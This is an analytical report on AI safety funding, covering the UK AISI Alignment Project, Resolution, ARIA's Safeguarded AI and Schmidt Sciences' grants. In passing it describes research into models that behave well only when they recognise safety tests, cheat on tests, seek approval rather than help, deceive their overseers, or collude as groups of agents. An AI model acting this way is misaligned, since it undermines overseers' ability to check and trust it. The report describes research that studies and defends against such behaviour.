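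Applicants who got through had about four weeks to write a full application with a research sponsor from AISI. The sponsor commented on the method, the risks and the budget, and checked the final draft. A separate panel then assessed the applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", since they would tend to favour proposals they had helped improve. The sponsors' involvement still gave AISI's scientists a good deal of influence over what the winning projects contained.

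The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with winners from only eight countries. The success rate was about 7%, compared with under 2% for OpenAI's Fast Grants and about 10% for the AI Safety Fund's second cohort.

AISI had planned to tell applicants the result in November 2025 but announced the awards on 20 February 2026. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers put the enlarged fund at over £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000. At the exchange rate of the day, that was about a third more than the average of about $450,000 in the AI Safety Fund's second cohort.

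#### Terms that suited universities

AISI paid grantees monthly in arrears, after they had reported on their progress, and made advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover several months of salaries before the money arrives, but a nonprofit with three employees may not be able to. The rules barred doctoral students from leading a project unless their university employed them. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant, but it warned that it was less likely to fund people with no research record.

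Most awards were short. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. When several applicants asked at a webinar how they could start within two weeks of signing if they still had to hire, AISI replied that they could build recruitment into the timetable. AISI would pay for a doctoral student's work on the project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate.

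A short grant with a detailed budget is a normal way to spend public money, since taxpayers are entitled to know what they got, but it pays for a piece of research rather than an organisation. Because the grants are paid in arrears, much of the £27 million had been promised but not yet paid when the government announced it. A 24-month project that began in early 2026 will receive its last payment in 2028.

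### What the money bought

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received money for a system called Scientist AI. A language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text from the web, and it can learn to imitate the rumour, sales talk and lies in that text as well as the careful reporting. LawZero wants to label the training data by source and trustworthiness, so that the model treats "a doctor's leaflet states this" differently from "an anonymous commenter claims this". It aims to build a model that learns how people deceive each other without learning to deceive.

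The system also has two parts that check each other. One proposes explanations and the other tests them, and they must communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning it judges claims but does not pursue its own goals. A checker with no goals has no reason to mislead anyone. But readable messages are useful only if they reflect the computation that produced the answer, and a model can write a plausible explanation that does not.

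Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading another of the projects. They work on mechanism design, the study of rules that produce a good result even when people have private knowledge and interests of their own. The classic example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because a lower bid can only lose them the item and a higher one can only make them overpay. The auctioneer can therefore learn these values without having to trust the bidders.

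Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to find rules of this kind for AI systems whose aims nobody can fully check. One part of their project concerns memory, because engineers can decide what an AI system remembers, which employers cannot do with their employees. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test will get better at spotting tests if it remembers earlier ones. Erasing its memory each time prevents this, but a system that remembers nothing is less useful to the people it serves. The researchers hope to work out when the added safety justifies the loss of usefulness.

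Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work more directly on how models are trained. Ordinary training methods adjust a model step by step until its errors are small, but many different models have small errors, and it is hard to predict which one training will produce. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed a method whose results follow a known probability distribution. The grant pays for larger-scale tests of the method, including tests of whether researchers can use its predictability to steer training towards a well-behaved model when a simpler but misaligned one would score as well.

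None of the three projects resembles the model testing that the AI companies chose to fund through the AI Safety Fund. All three may fail, and even if they succeed, they might take years to influence how companies train their models. A government fund can accept that risk and delay more easily than a company with a product to launch.

### The backers

By February 2026 the Alignment Project had 16 backers, including AISI itself. The two government announcements give a sum for only two of them.

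| Kind of backer | Names | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AISI, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | not given |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute | not given |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI £5.6 million; Amazon up to £5 million in credits |
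| Philanthropies | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy | not given |
| Startup funders | Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | not given |
| EA-linked fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | not given |

The list may make the coalition look broader than it is. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic, along with Amazon, as a source of computing, so Anthropic may have given no cash. The startup funders' role may mainly be to invest in companies. Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer OpenAI's grant, but it is unclear whether it also gave its own money.

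Most of the money came from outside effective altruism. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the clearest EA-linked backer, joined in February 2026, when the institute's fund grew by £12 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that. The other £6.4 million, less than a quarter of the institute's whole fund, also covered Microsoft, the Australian government and any other additions. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's share was therefore probably small, although some of the startup funders may also have donors in the movement.

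AISI controlled most of the process for choosing grants, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each coalition member to score applications by its own criteria. That might have let an AI company steer its money away from critics. OpenAI had promised not to affect the choices, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes its money as paying for more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. At the average award, the £12 million that arrived in February would have paid for about 27 of the 60 projects, so it greatly increased the number of winners but probably had little effect on their ranking.

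The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says seven advisers guided the programme's direction. Most are university professors, but a few have ties that bear on independence. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which has long depended on EA-linked donors. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board. Yoshua Bengio advised a programme that gave money to the nonprofit he founded. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few senior people. AISI took conflicts of interest into account from the first stage of the review, and the advisers were not the selection board, so there is no reason to think that Bengio chose his own project.

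Judging by the projects AISI has highlighted, the recipients were mainly established academics from other fields. Most could return to their old subjects if the money ended. That is good for the researchers and widens the range of ideas, but it means a grant can bring someone into alignment for a year without keeping them there.

### What the comparison with Open Philanthropy counts

Transformer welcomed the launch in July 2025, noting that the £15 million (about $20 million) was more than the roughly $12 million it estimated Open Philanthropy had spent on "technical alignment and oversight projects" in 2024.

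Transformer's comparison covers only alignment research, so it does not show that the British government had overtaken the main EA-linked donor in AI safety funding overall. Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety was $46 million to $63.6 million, depending on the count. The article does not list the grants behind the $12 million, so readers cannot tell how Transformer separated alignment from fields such as interpretability. It discloses that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder.

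The two sums also cover different periods. Open Philanthropy's $12 million was one donor's giving in one year, while the Alignment Project's money came from a coalition, for a single round of projects that could run for two years. Still, it seems fair to say that, for research on making advanced AI do what people intend, a government-led fund had put up more money in one round than the largest donor had spent in the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, about three times the donor's figure, but its lead lasted only a few months.

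### The second round that did not open

When they announced the 60 awards, both the government and AISI said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, AISI said it still expected applications to reopen then. By August, AISI had updated *The Alignment Project* to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change, and no date, subject or sum for the further programmes.

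Meanwhile, people who had run the project were leaving. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, was founding a nonprofit with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to AI. More members of the alignment team were to follow. The founders launched the organisation as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley.

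The departures may have contributed to the end of the second round. They would have made it harder to run, because the programme relied on AISI's alignment researchers to help applicants before the decision and grantees afterwards. But AISI has not given this as the reason, and the founders of Resolution drew no connection in their announcement. Funding could also explain it. The first round had used up the £12 million that new partners brought, so a second would have needed new pledges, and AISI's own budget was due to fall by £6 million in April 2026.

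The first cohort was in a position a little like that of OpenAI's Fast Grants winners, whose sponsoring team broke up soon after they applied. The Alignment Project's grantees were typically to have monthly calls with a research sponsor, so any whose sponsor went to Resolution needed a new one. Their money was more secure than the advice, because their funding agreements with a government department or another backer did not depend on who worked there.

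### Resolution's money and Irving's reasons

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution up to $160 million. Resolution describes this as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing. The base alone is three times the size of the whole Alignment Project, which was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution.

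Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to announcing its winners. An open competition with 800 applicants should take longer than a decision about one well-known group that had no public competitors, but the longer wait still matters to a researcher with an urgent idea.

Irving and his co-founders said they started Resolution because companies may build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years, and alignment research may not be ready in time. They see the companies' approach of finding and correcting bad behaviour as mostly reactive, and think it gives no principled grounds for expecting good behaviour in untested situations.

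Irving gave an example of the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. Irving worries that good behaviour may also fail to carry over in the far larger jump from AI that people can supervise to AI that they cannot. He granted that better models may generalise better, but he did not want to rely on it.

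Resolution's alternative is to combine mathematical theory with experiments. A theorist can try to prove that a method of supervision would work on a simplified model of a superintelligent system. Irving admitted that nobody can yet do this for the methods now in use. The founders expect to test many approaches at once and to hand much of the work to AI systems, which had recently become useful for mathematical research. Running those systems at scale is expensive, which is partly why the founders want a large organisation. They also argued that researchers who work together would notice connections sooner than separate groups that compare notes every six months, and that one organisation could afford the security that companies may demand before sharing their strongest models.

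They had considered joining an AI company, where models and computing are easier to get, but decided against it partly because, as they put it, "We might need to yell". If their research shows only that alignment is very hard, they want to be free to say so publicly. They also believed that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

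These are reasons for independence from AI companies, which AISI already had in that sense, and the founders' announcement does not explain why they left the government. Pay may have been one consideration, since Resolution promises salaries well above those at nonprofits and universities, but the founders did not mention it as a motive. Their need for very large sums is better documented. They set out to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the early work succeeded, while AISI's entire budget was due to be £60 million a year.

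The move also changes the answers to the three questions. AISI's alignment staff chose among hundreds of outsiders to fund, using public money and contributions from many partners. The people who went to Resolution now do research in-house with money from the largest EA-linked funder, and they have a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers.

Resolution's founders recognised that experienced researchers who can lead a team are scarce, and that a new organisation that pays well may draw them away from smaller groups. They promised to support smaller organisations in their talks with funders. They did not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and acknowledged that this could leave fewer opportunities for newcomers. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, but the founders hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they can show results.

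## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

Like AISI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds AI safety research. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. The programme originally aimed to let an AI system act only when a mathematical proof showed that the risk was low enough. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's largest planned award, and it has since put much of the budget into secure software.

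### An agency built around its programme directors

Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to Boris Johnson, devised ARIA as a British version of DARPA, the agency that develops new technology for the American military. The government department that houses AISI also sponsors ARIA, but ARIA operates at arm's length from ministers. ARIA had 86 staff and spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Kathleen Fisher, who came from DARPA, has been its chief executive since February 2026.

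ARIA hires scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as programme directors, each of whom designs and runs a programme. A director writes a "thesis" explaining the idea, issues calls for proposals based on it, and adjusts the programme as results come in. ARIA does not try to spend its whole budget. It can expand, change or stop a programme during the year, and in 2025–26 it spent about £32 million less than its limit.

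A director therefore has more control than any one person had over the Alignment Project. ARIA's freedom has critics. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that one American-owned company set up its British arm three weeks before its ARIA deal began. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. Its 2025–26 accounts fit that claim, showing 14.6% going abroad, though British subsidiaries of American firms may count as British.

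### From a model of the world to a proof

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", was the first director of Safeguarded AI. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that the usual safety tests can reveal a danger but cannot show that there is none, because evaluators and red teams can try only a limited number of inputs and users will try others. He wanted a guarantee that would cover every situation the system might plausibly encounter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with other researchers, groups his plan with similar proposals, including one by Yoshua Bengio.

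The work starts with a mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI system will operate. AI assistants help write the model, and human experts check it because everything else depends on it. The model must also account for what people do not know, using probabilities where they can estimate them, as with tomorrow's weather, and a range of possibilities where they cannot.

The experts then define what counts as safe, in terms of the model. Dalrymple gave an example that limits the harm an AI controller may cause:

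P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

The second half of the condition keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway. But a controller that ignored an accident it could have prevented would also pass, so a real specification would need more clauses.

Next, engineers train the controller, and another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a powerful AI that nobody trusts can do the search while a small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the result. If the proof fails, the checker returns an error message or an example of where the controller goes wrong, and training continues. The controller goes into use only once a proof has passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

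### How this would work for an electricity grid

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's main examples, and ARIA funded a team at Oxford to work on it. Britain's future grid will include millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for a traditional central control system. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, the team wants to coordinate these devices with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. Grid operators have not adopted the method because it has no safety guarantees. In a project called SAGEflex, the team is writing safety specifications, a graded set of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

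Under Dalrymple's scheme, the model would describe the power lines, electricity demand, the weather and how the batteries behave. The specification might say that the daily risk of a blackout caused by the AI must stay below 1 in 10,000. A controller could have a risk of 1 in 100,000 on 364 ordinary days and 1 in 100 on one freezing day without wind. Its average risk would be about 1 in 27,000, which is below the limit, but it would still fail because Dalrymple's bound has to hold under every condition in the model, including that cold day.

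It may be too hard to prove in advance that a large neural network will behave safely in every state of the grid. As an alternative, Dalrymple suggested checking each action just before the AI takes it. A second, simpler controller stands by solely to return the grid to a safe state. Each check must establish that this backup would very probably still be able to do so after the action. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The grid starts in a state from which the backup can rescue it, and every permitted action leaves it in another such state, so a rescue is always possible, apart from the small risk allowed at each step.

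The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the experts forgot that thousands of cars might start charging at once after a price change, the proof would be correct but wouldn't apply to the real grid. Dalrymple wanted software to compare incoming data with the model while the system ran and warn people when the two diverged.

### Three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. Sceptics said that nobody could define real-world safety precisely enough to prove it, that AI systems trained to be provably safe would perform too badly to compete, and that businesses would not use them anyway.

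Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, lists £14.2 million for the software and interfaces, and ARIA's list of projects in *Safeguarded AI* shows £18 million for machine learning. That left about £27 million for the rest of the programme.

| Technical area | What it was to build | Budget | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs; software to store and check them; interfaces for human experts; research on who should decide acceptable risks | £14.2 million for software and interfaces; theory and social research from the remaining £27 million | 22 on theory; three to six expected on software and interfaces |
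| Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, finds proofs and trains controllers that are easy to verify | £18 million | One nonprofit, after a first phase with up to five teams |
| Applications | Working systems in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | From the remaining £27 million | Nine in the first phase |

The theorists were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages, and ARIA intended to publish the tools for anyone to use. The machine-learning work was to be secret, because a method for making an AI system reliably meet any specification would work just as well for a harmful specification. Dalrymple therefore wanted a secure institution whose board would weigh the risks of every release.

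He also hoped that the programme would change how AI companies and governments behave. In a later edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) treated the race to build advanced AI as a game in which each player decides whether to use the strongest systems only inside a gatekeeper. He assumed that people then thought the safe route would take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, which would make cooperation unattractive. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, each player would have good reason to hold back as long as the others did. His numbers were guesses, but by this reasoning the £59 million programme had to demonstrate something commercially useful.

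### The machine-learning award is cancelled

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award just before applications were due to close. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the skills he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a call.

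ARIA dropped an £18 million competition after two conversations, which few public funders could do. The nonprofit that might have won missed out on a grant larger than all of AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants combined. But ARIA had paid the first-phase teams to develop their proposals, and it moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools.

Dalrymple's reasoning is most convincing for writing models and finding proofs, because general-purpose AI was improving quickly at mathematics and programming. It is less convincing for training controllers that are easy to verify. An AI company has little reason to accept a weaker AI system for the sake of a proof, and Dalrymple had noted in the thesis that little research was going into such guarantees.

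ARIA next shifted the focus of the programme's applications to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have become the normal way to use it. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. It let the nine application teams finish but cancelled the planned second phase. Early in 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann succeeded him as director.

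### Ammann's thesis

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis, published in May 2026, starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it. She wants to build open-source tools that let large numbers of agents produce software and other designs, along with proofs that these work as specified.

Existing proof software was made for people, who work slowly and on one thing at a time. Ammann's version would work more like a shared database, where thousands of agents could try different approaches in parallel and add a theorem only with a valid proof. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most business databases.

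The tools should also handle physical systems, including grids run by neural networks. A direct proof that such a grid stays stable may not be feasible, so Ammann proposes using certificates. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system moves towards its resting state, like the height of a ball rolling down a bowl. Finding such a quantity for the grid, and showing that it always falls, would prove that the grid will settle. A neural network can learn a Lyapunov function that no human could write down, and checking it takes much less work than finding it.

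Ammann dropped the hope of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers, which she thought had become less likely since 2024. The programme's stated purpose is now "societal resilience", which mostly means making important systems harder to attack or break. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA published its first call under the new plan on 20 May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the agency offered £20 million to teams that would build security software and prove its main properties. It argued that AI was making attacks cheaper. For example, one of Anthropic's models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders have to fix every flaw because attackers need only one, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

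About a decade ago, DARPA showed that this was possible. Under a programme that Fisher created, software with proven components withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. But verification took a lot of labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA expects AI to do much of this work. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 tasks, which were far smaller than an operating system. Ready-made language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 27% in Lean, a language used by mathematicians.

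Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, which a separate team of testers then attacks for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and agree their next target with ARIA. The attacks matter because a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. ARIA allows up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, so over eight cycles computing could take about half of a £3 million award.

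ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams of builders and one of testers. By December 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. A further cycle opened on 4 September, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA expected to choose a small number of projects and reserved the right to choose none. Projects must end by November 2027, so any chosen in this cycle would have about a year.

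### How much of it is still AI safety?

The £22 million for cybersecurity is 37% of the programme's budget. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading example of what the new tools might produce, would be useful even if AI stopped improving. It protects people against attackers, whether or not they use AI, but does not change what an AI system tries to do. ARIA's reclassification of the programme supports the view that this is general security work. In June 2026 the programme was in the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI", but by the autumn ARIA had moved it to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which is concerned with extending tools like encryption into the physical world.

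The case for still calling the work AI safety depends on how the proofs would be used. The question behind OpenAI's Fast Grants was how people could judge a superhuman model's code. Proof checking is a partial answer, because it works whether or not the model that wrote the code is honest. Dalrymple similarly argued that a model in training can learn to pass a set of tests by cheating, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Some of the new projects also deal directly with control, since software that reliably contains an AI agent limits the damage if the agent has bad aims.

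Ammann acknowledges limits to this argument. Her plan assumes that the agents doing the work will be useful without blind trust, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". People also have to write and check the specifications, and a deceptive model could mislead them at that stage.

For comparisons with other funders, it seems reasonable to count at most £37 million as AI safety and the £22 million as cybersecurity with some safety value. Even the £37 million includes a lot of mathematics that theoretical computer scientists might have done anyway, such as work on Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run in parallel. The exact split is uncertain because the published sums do not fit together easily. If the tools received the original £14.2 million plus the full £18 million, and cybersecurity received £22 million,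 less than £5 million would remain for the 22 theory projects, the social research and the nine application teams. That looks too little, so ARIA either moved less than £18 million or is spending more than £59 million.

### The directors and the researchers they chose

Taxpayers fund the programme. Most of the researchers are academics, and universities lead at least 16 of the 22 theory projects. One exception is Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of AI safety at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a small organisation whose concerns are close to those of EA-linked donors. Most of the other researchers could return to ordinary computer science if ARIA's funding stopped.

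The directors matter more here than in the other programmes because they have so much control. According to the biographies in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked as a senior engineer at Twitter and spent five years developing his ideas about proofs and AI before he joined the agency. Ammann has worked for nearly a decade on "making transformative AI go well" and founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists.

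The biographies do not mention who funded this earlier work. Ammann entered the field when EA-linked donors supplied most of its outside money, so some of them may have supported her organisation, but this is a guess. Even if they did, that would not make Safeguarded AI an EA-linked programme. Ammann's main decision so far has been to concentrate on cybersecurity, which brings the programme closer to Fisher's work at DARPA than to the research EA-linked donors usually fund.

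It is also unclear whether Ammann still runs the programme. In December 2026 ARIA's page still announced her appointment, but the list of team members no longer included her. ARIA gave no explanation there, and the list may have been incomplete.

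## Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants, 2025 to 2026

Eric Schmidt helped pay for OpenAI's Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund in 2023. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, the foundation he and his wife Wendy set up in 2024, began its own safety programme. It has since made a second round of grants and opened three more calls, one jointly with ARIA. By 1 November 2026 it had not announced winners from those three calls.

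### A small part of a science foundation

Schmidt Sciences funds climate research, astrophysics, biology and space science as well as AI, and most of its AI money has little to do with safety. Manifund says the wider AI portfolio focuses mainly on useful applications and faster progress in AI, and estimates that about two of the 11 people in the foundation's AI department work on safety.

The foundation's best-known AI grants are the AI2050 fellowships, which support researchers whose work might help AI turn out well for humanity by 2050. The 28 academics in the 2025 group share more than $18 million, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). That is nearly twice what the first safety round cost. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that the 2026 group also has 28 members.

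A few fellows work on safety. The 2025 fellows include Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, 2025), and Philip Torr at Oxford, who had already shared in grants from OpenAI and the British government. But the fellowships cover any subject that might make AI beneficial, so counting them would roughly triple the foundation's 2025 safety total and make it misleading.

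### The first round: 27 projects on testing language models

Schmidt Sciences announced its first 27 safety grants on 11 February 2025, in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The grants averaged about $370,000. Schmidt Sciences wanted practical, well-founded methods for testing large language models.

Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, called the science of AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". The foundation argued that each company has a reason to leave the work to others, because a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying, for example, would help every developer, including competitors of the company that paid for it. Universities do not have this incentive, but they lack the computing power and the access to models. Belinsky was right about governments, which had funded little AI safety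 research.

An average grant of $370,000 pays for a couple of researchers, but is far less than the cost of training a leading model. The Center for AI Safety therefore offered computing power, and OpenAI offered access to its models through its API. The API doesn't expose a model's internal computations, so researchers studying those still have to use models with published weights.

The recipients had very different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio has warned in recent years about systems that escape human control, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member who advises the Alignment Project, was also a recipient.

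#### Three of the questions

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists all the projects. One would use interpretability to detect test-set contamination, which happens when a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data. The model may then remember the answers, so its score is a poor measure of how it would handle new problems. Researchers usually search the training data for the questions, but outsiders rarely have that data. Interpretability could work without it, because recalling an answer may leave a different trace inside the model from working it out. A second project examines what should count as contamination, since a model that has seen a very similar problem has an advantage, much as a student does after doing the exercises.

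Another project, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", takes its name from an engineering standard of 99.999%. Agents need such figures because their errors add up. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent finishes only 37% of its tasks, although it looks nearly perfect at each step. If it were 99.999% reliable at each step, it would finish 99.9%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, so real agents may do better or worse.

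A fourth project applies conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques that turn an unreliable detector into one with a known error rate. Suppose researchers have a detector score 999 unsafe answers for danger, then set the alarm at the 50th-lowest score. The next unsafe answer has at most a 50 in 1,000 chance, or 5%, of scoring below that level and being missed. This limit holds however bad the detector is, although a bad one will also flag many harmless answers. It holds only if the new answer comes from the same mix as the first 999, which may not be true during an attack, because attackers try to produce something the model's developers have not seen.

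### The second round: models that reason before they answer

In April 2025 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals, under the title *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, on the safety of models that use more computing while they answer. Companies had found that this helps models solve hard problems, usually by letting them write out a long chain of reasoning first. People can check the written reasoning, and several of the 20 projects in this round test whether it matches what led the model to its answer. One looks for "Hawthorne effects", changes in behaviour caused by being watched, which are named after factory studies in which workers were thought to have reacted this way.

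Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when, why and how language models engage in motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they already favour (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026). A simple test would be to ask a model to judge an argument twice, once with a hint that the user agrees with it. If the verdict changes and the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the model is justifying a verdict it reached for another reason. Caliskan's lab announced the award in April 2026, a year after the call, and reported no results.

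If her grant was typical, the 20 projects cost about $6 million. Manifund puts the foundation's 2025 safety giving at $10 million in 27 grants, which matches the first round alone. The two rounds together therefore probably total closer to $16 million, some of it paid in 2026.

### The 2026 call and its three aims

The foundation renamed the programme the Science of Trustworthy AI and became much more ambitious. Its main 2026 call offered up to $1 million in a lower tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in an upper tier, for projects of one to three years. Schmidt Sciences preferred the upper tier and wanted lead researchers in that tier to make the project their main work. Manifund expects the foundation to give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026, enough for four awards of $5 million.

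*Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out the research agenda, which compares current AI development to alchemy because developers add data and computing and hope that good behaviour will emerge.

The first aim is to explain why a model that behaves well in training may behave badly elsewhere. Sometimes the developers rewarded the wrong thing. In other cases they rewarded the right thing, but two different habits would have earned the reward. A model trained to be helpful could learn to help people or to win their approval, and as long as people approve only of real help, nobody can tell which it has learned. The difference appears when a user wants to hear something false. The foundation wants researchers to predict such failures before a model is released.

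The second aim is better measurement and lasting corrections. A test of honesty should measure honesty, predict what the model does in a hospital or an office, and keep working after developers start training models to pass it. Few tests meet all these conditions, and the foundation warned that it would look unfavorably on new benchmarks without a credible argument for their validity. It also wants methods that change what a model has learned, not only what it says.

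The third aim concerns work that people cannot check, because the AI is better at it than they are or because many AI systems are acting at once. OpenAI's Fast Grants funded research on the same problem. According to the agenda, the problem has become easier to study because models can now do some things that their supervisors cannot, so researchers no longer have to rely as much on theory.

### Detecting deception

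A separate call for interpretability research offered $300,000 to $1 million per project. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* defines deception as a contradiction between a model's output and what it internally represents as true, which excludes honest mistakes. This is much narrower than OpenAI's 2023 request for an "AI lie detector".

The best existing lie detectors for AI models are probes. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes statements they know to be true or false, train a small program to tell the two patterns apart, and run it on new answers. A probe can fail on a kind of lie that was absent from its training examples, and Schmidt Sciences acknowledges in its call that nobody has a universal detector.

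Applicants had to show that their tools beat methods that work without access to a model's internals. This is a demanding condition because a second model may catch many lies just by reading the conversation. Schmidt Sciences also asked for negative results showing where ordinary training beats interpretability-based methods, which a funder with a stake in the field might prefer not to see.

Schmidt Sciences called the programme a pilot that might lead to a much larger investment. It is also running a competition with researchers at Northeastern University. By its description, red teams compete against blue teams, which must uncover deceptive behaviour without being told what it is. This is a harder test of a tool than examples chosen by its inventors.

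### The joint call on groups of agents

On 11 June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in offering up to $10 million for research on large groups of AI agents. ARIA took part through its Scaling Trust programme, which is separate from Safeguarded AI.

Almost all safety tests examine one model at a time. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) anticipates millions of agents from different organisations negotiating and trading. Shopping agents might each follow their instructions and still set off a wave of buying that no owner intended. Selling agents might learn to keep prices high together without agreeing to. The funding call asked for simulated markets where researchers can observe this behaviour, studies of how groups of agents fail, tests of the systems that let agents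 identify and trust each other, and ways to monitor agents already in use.

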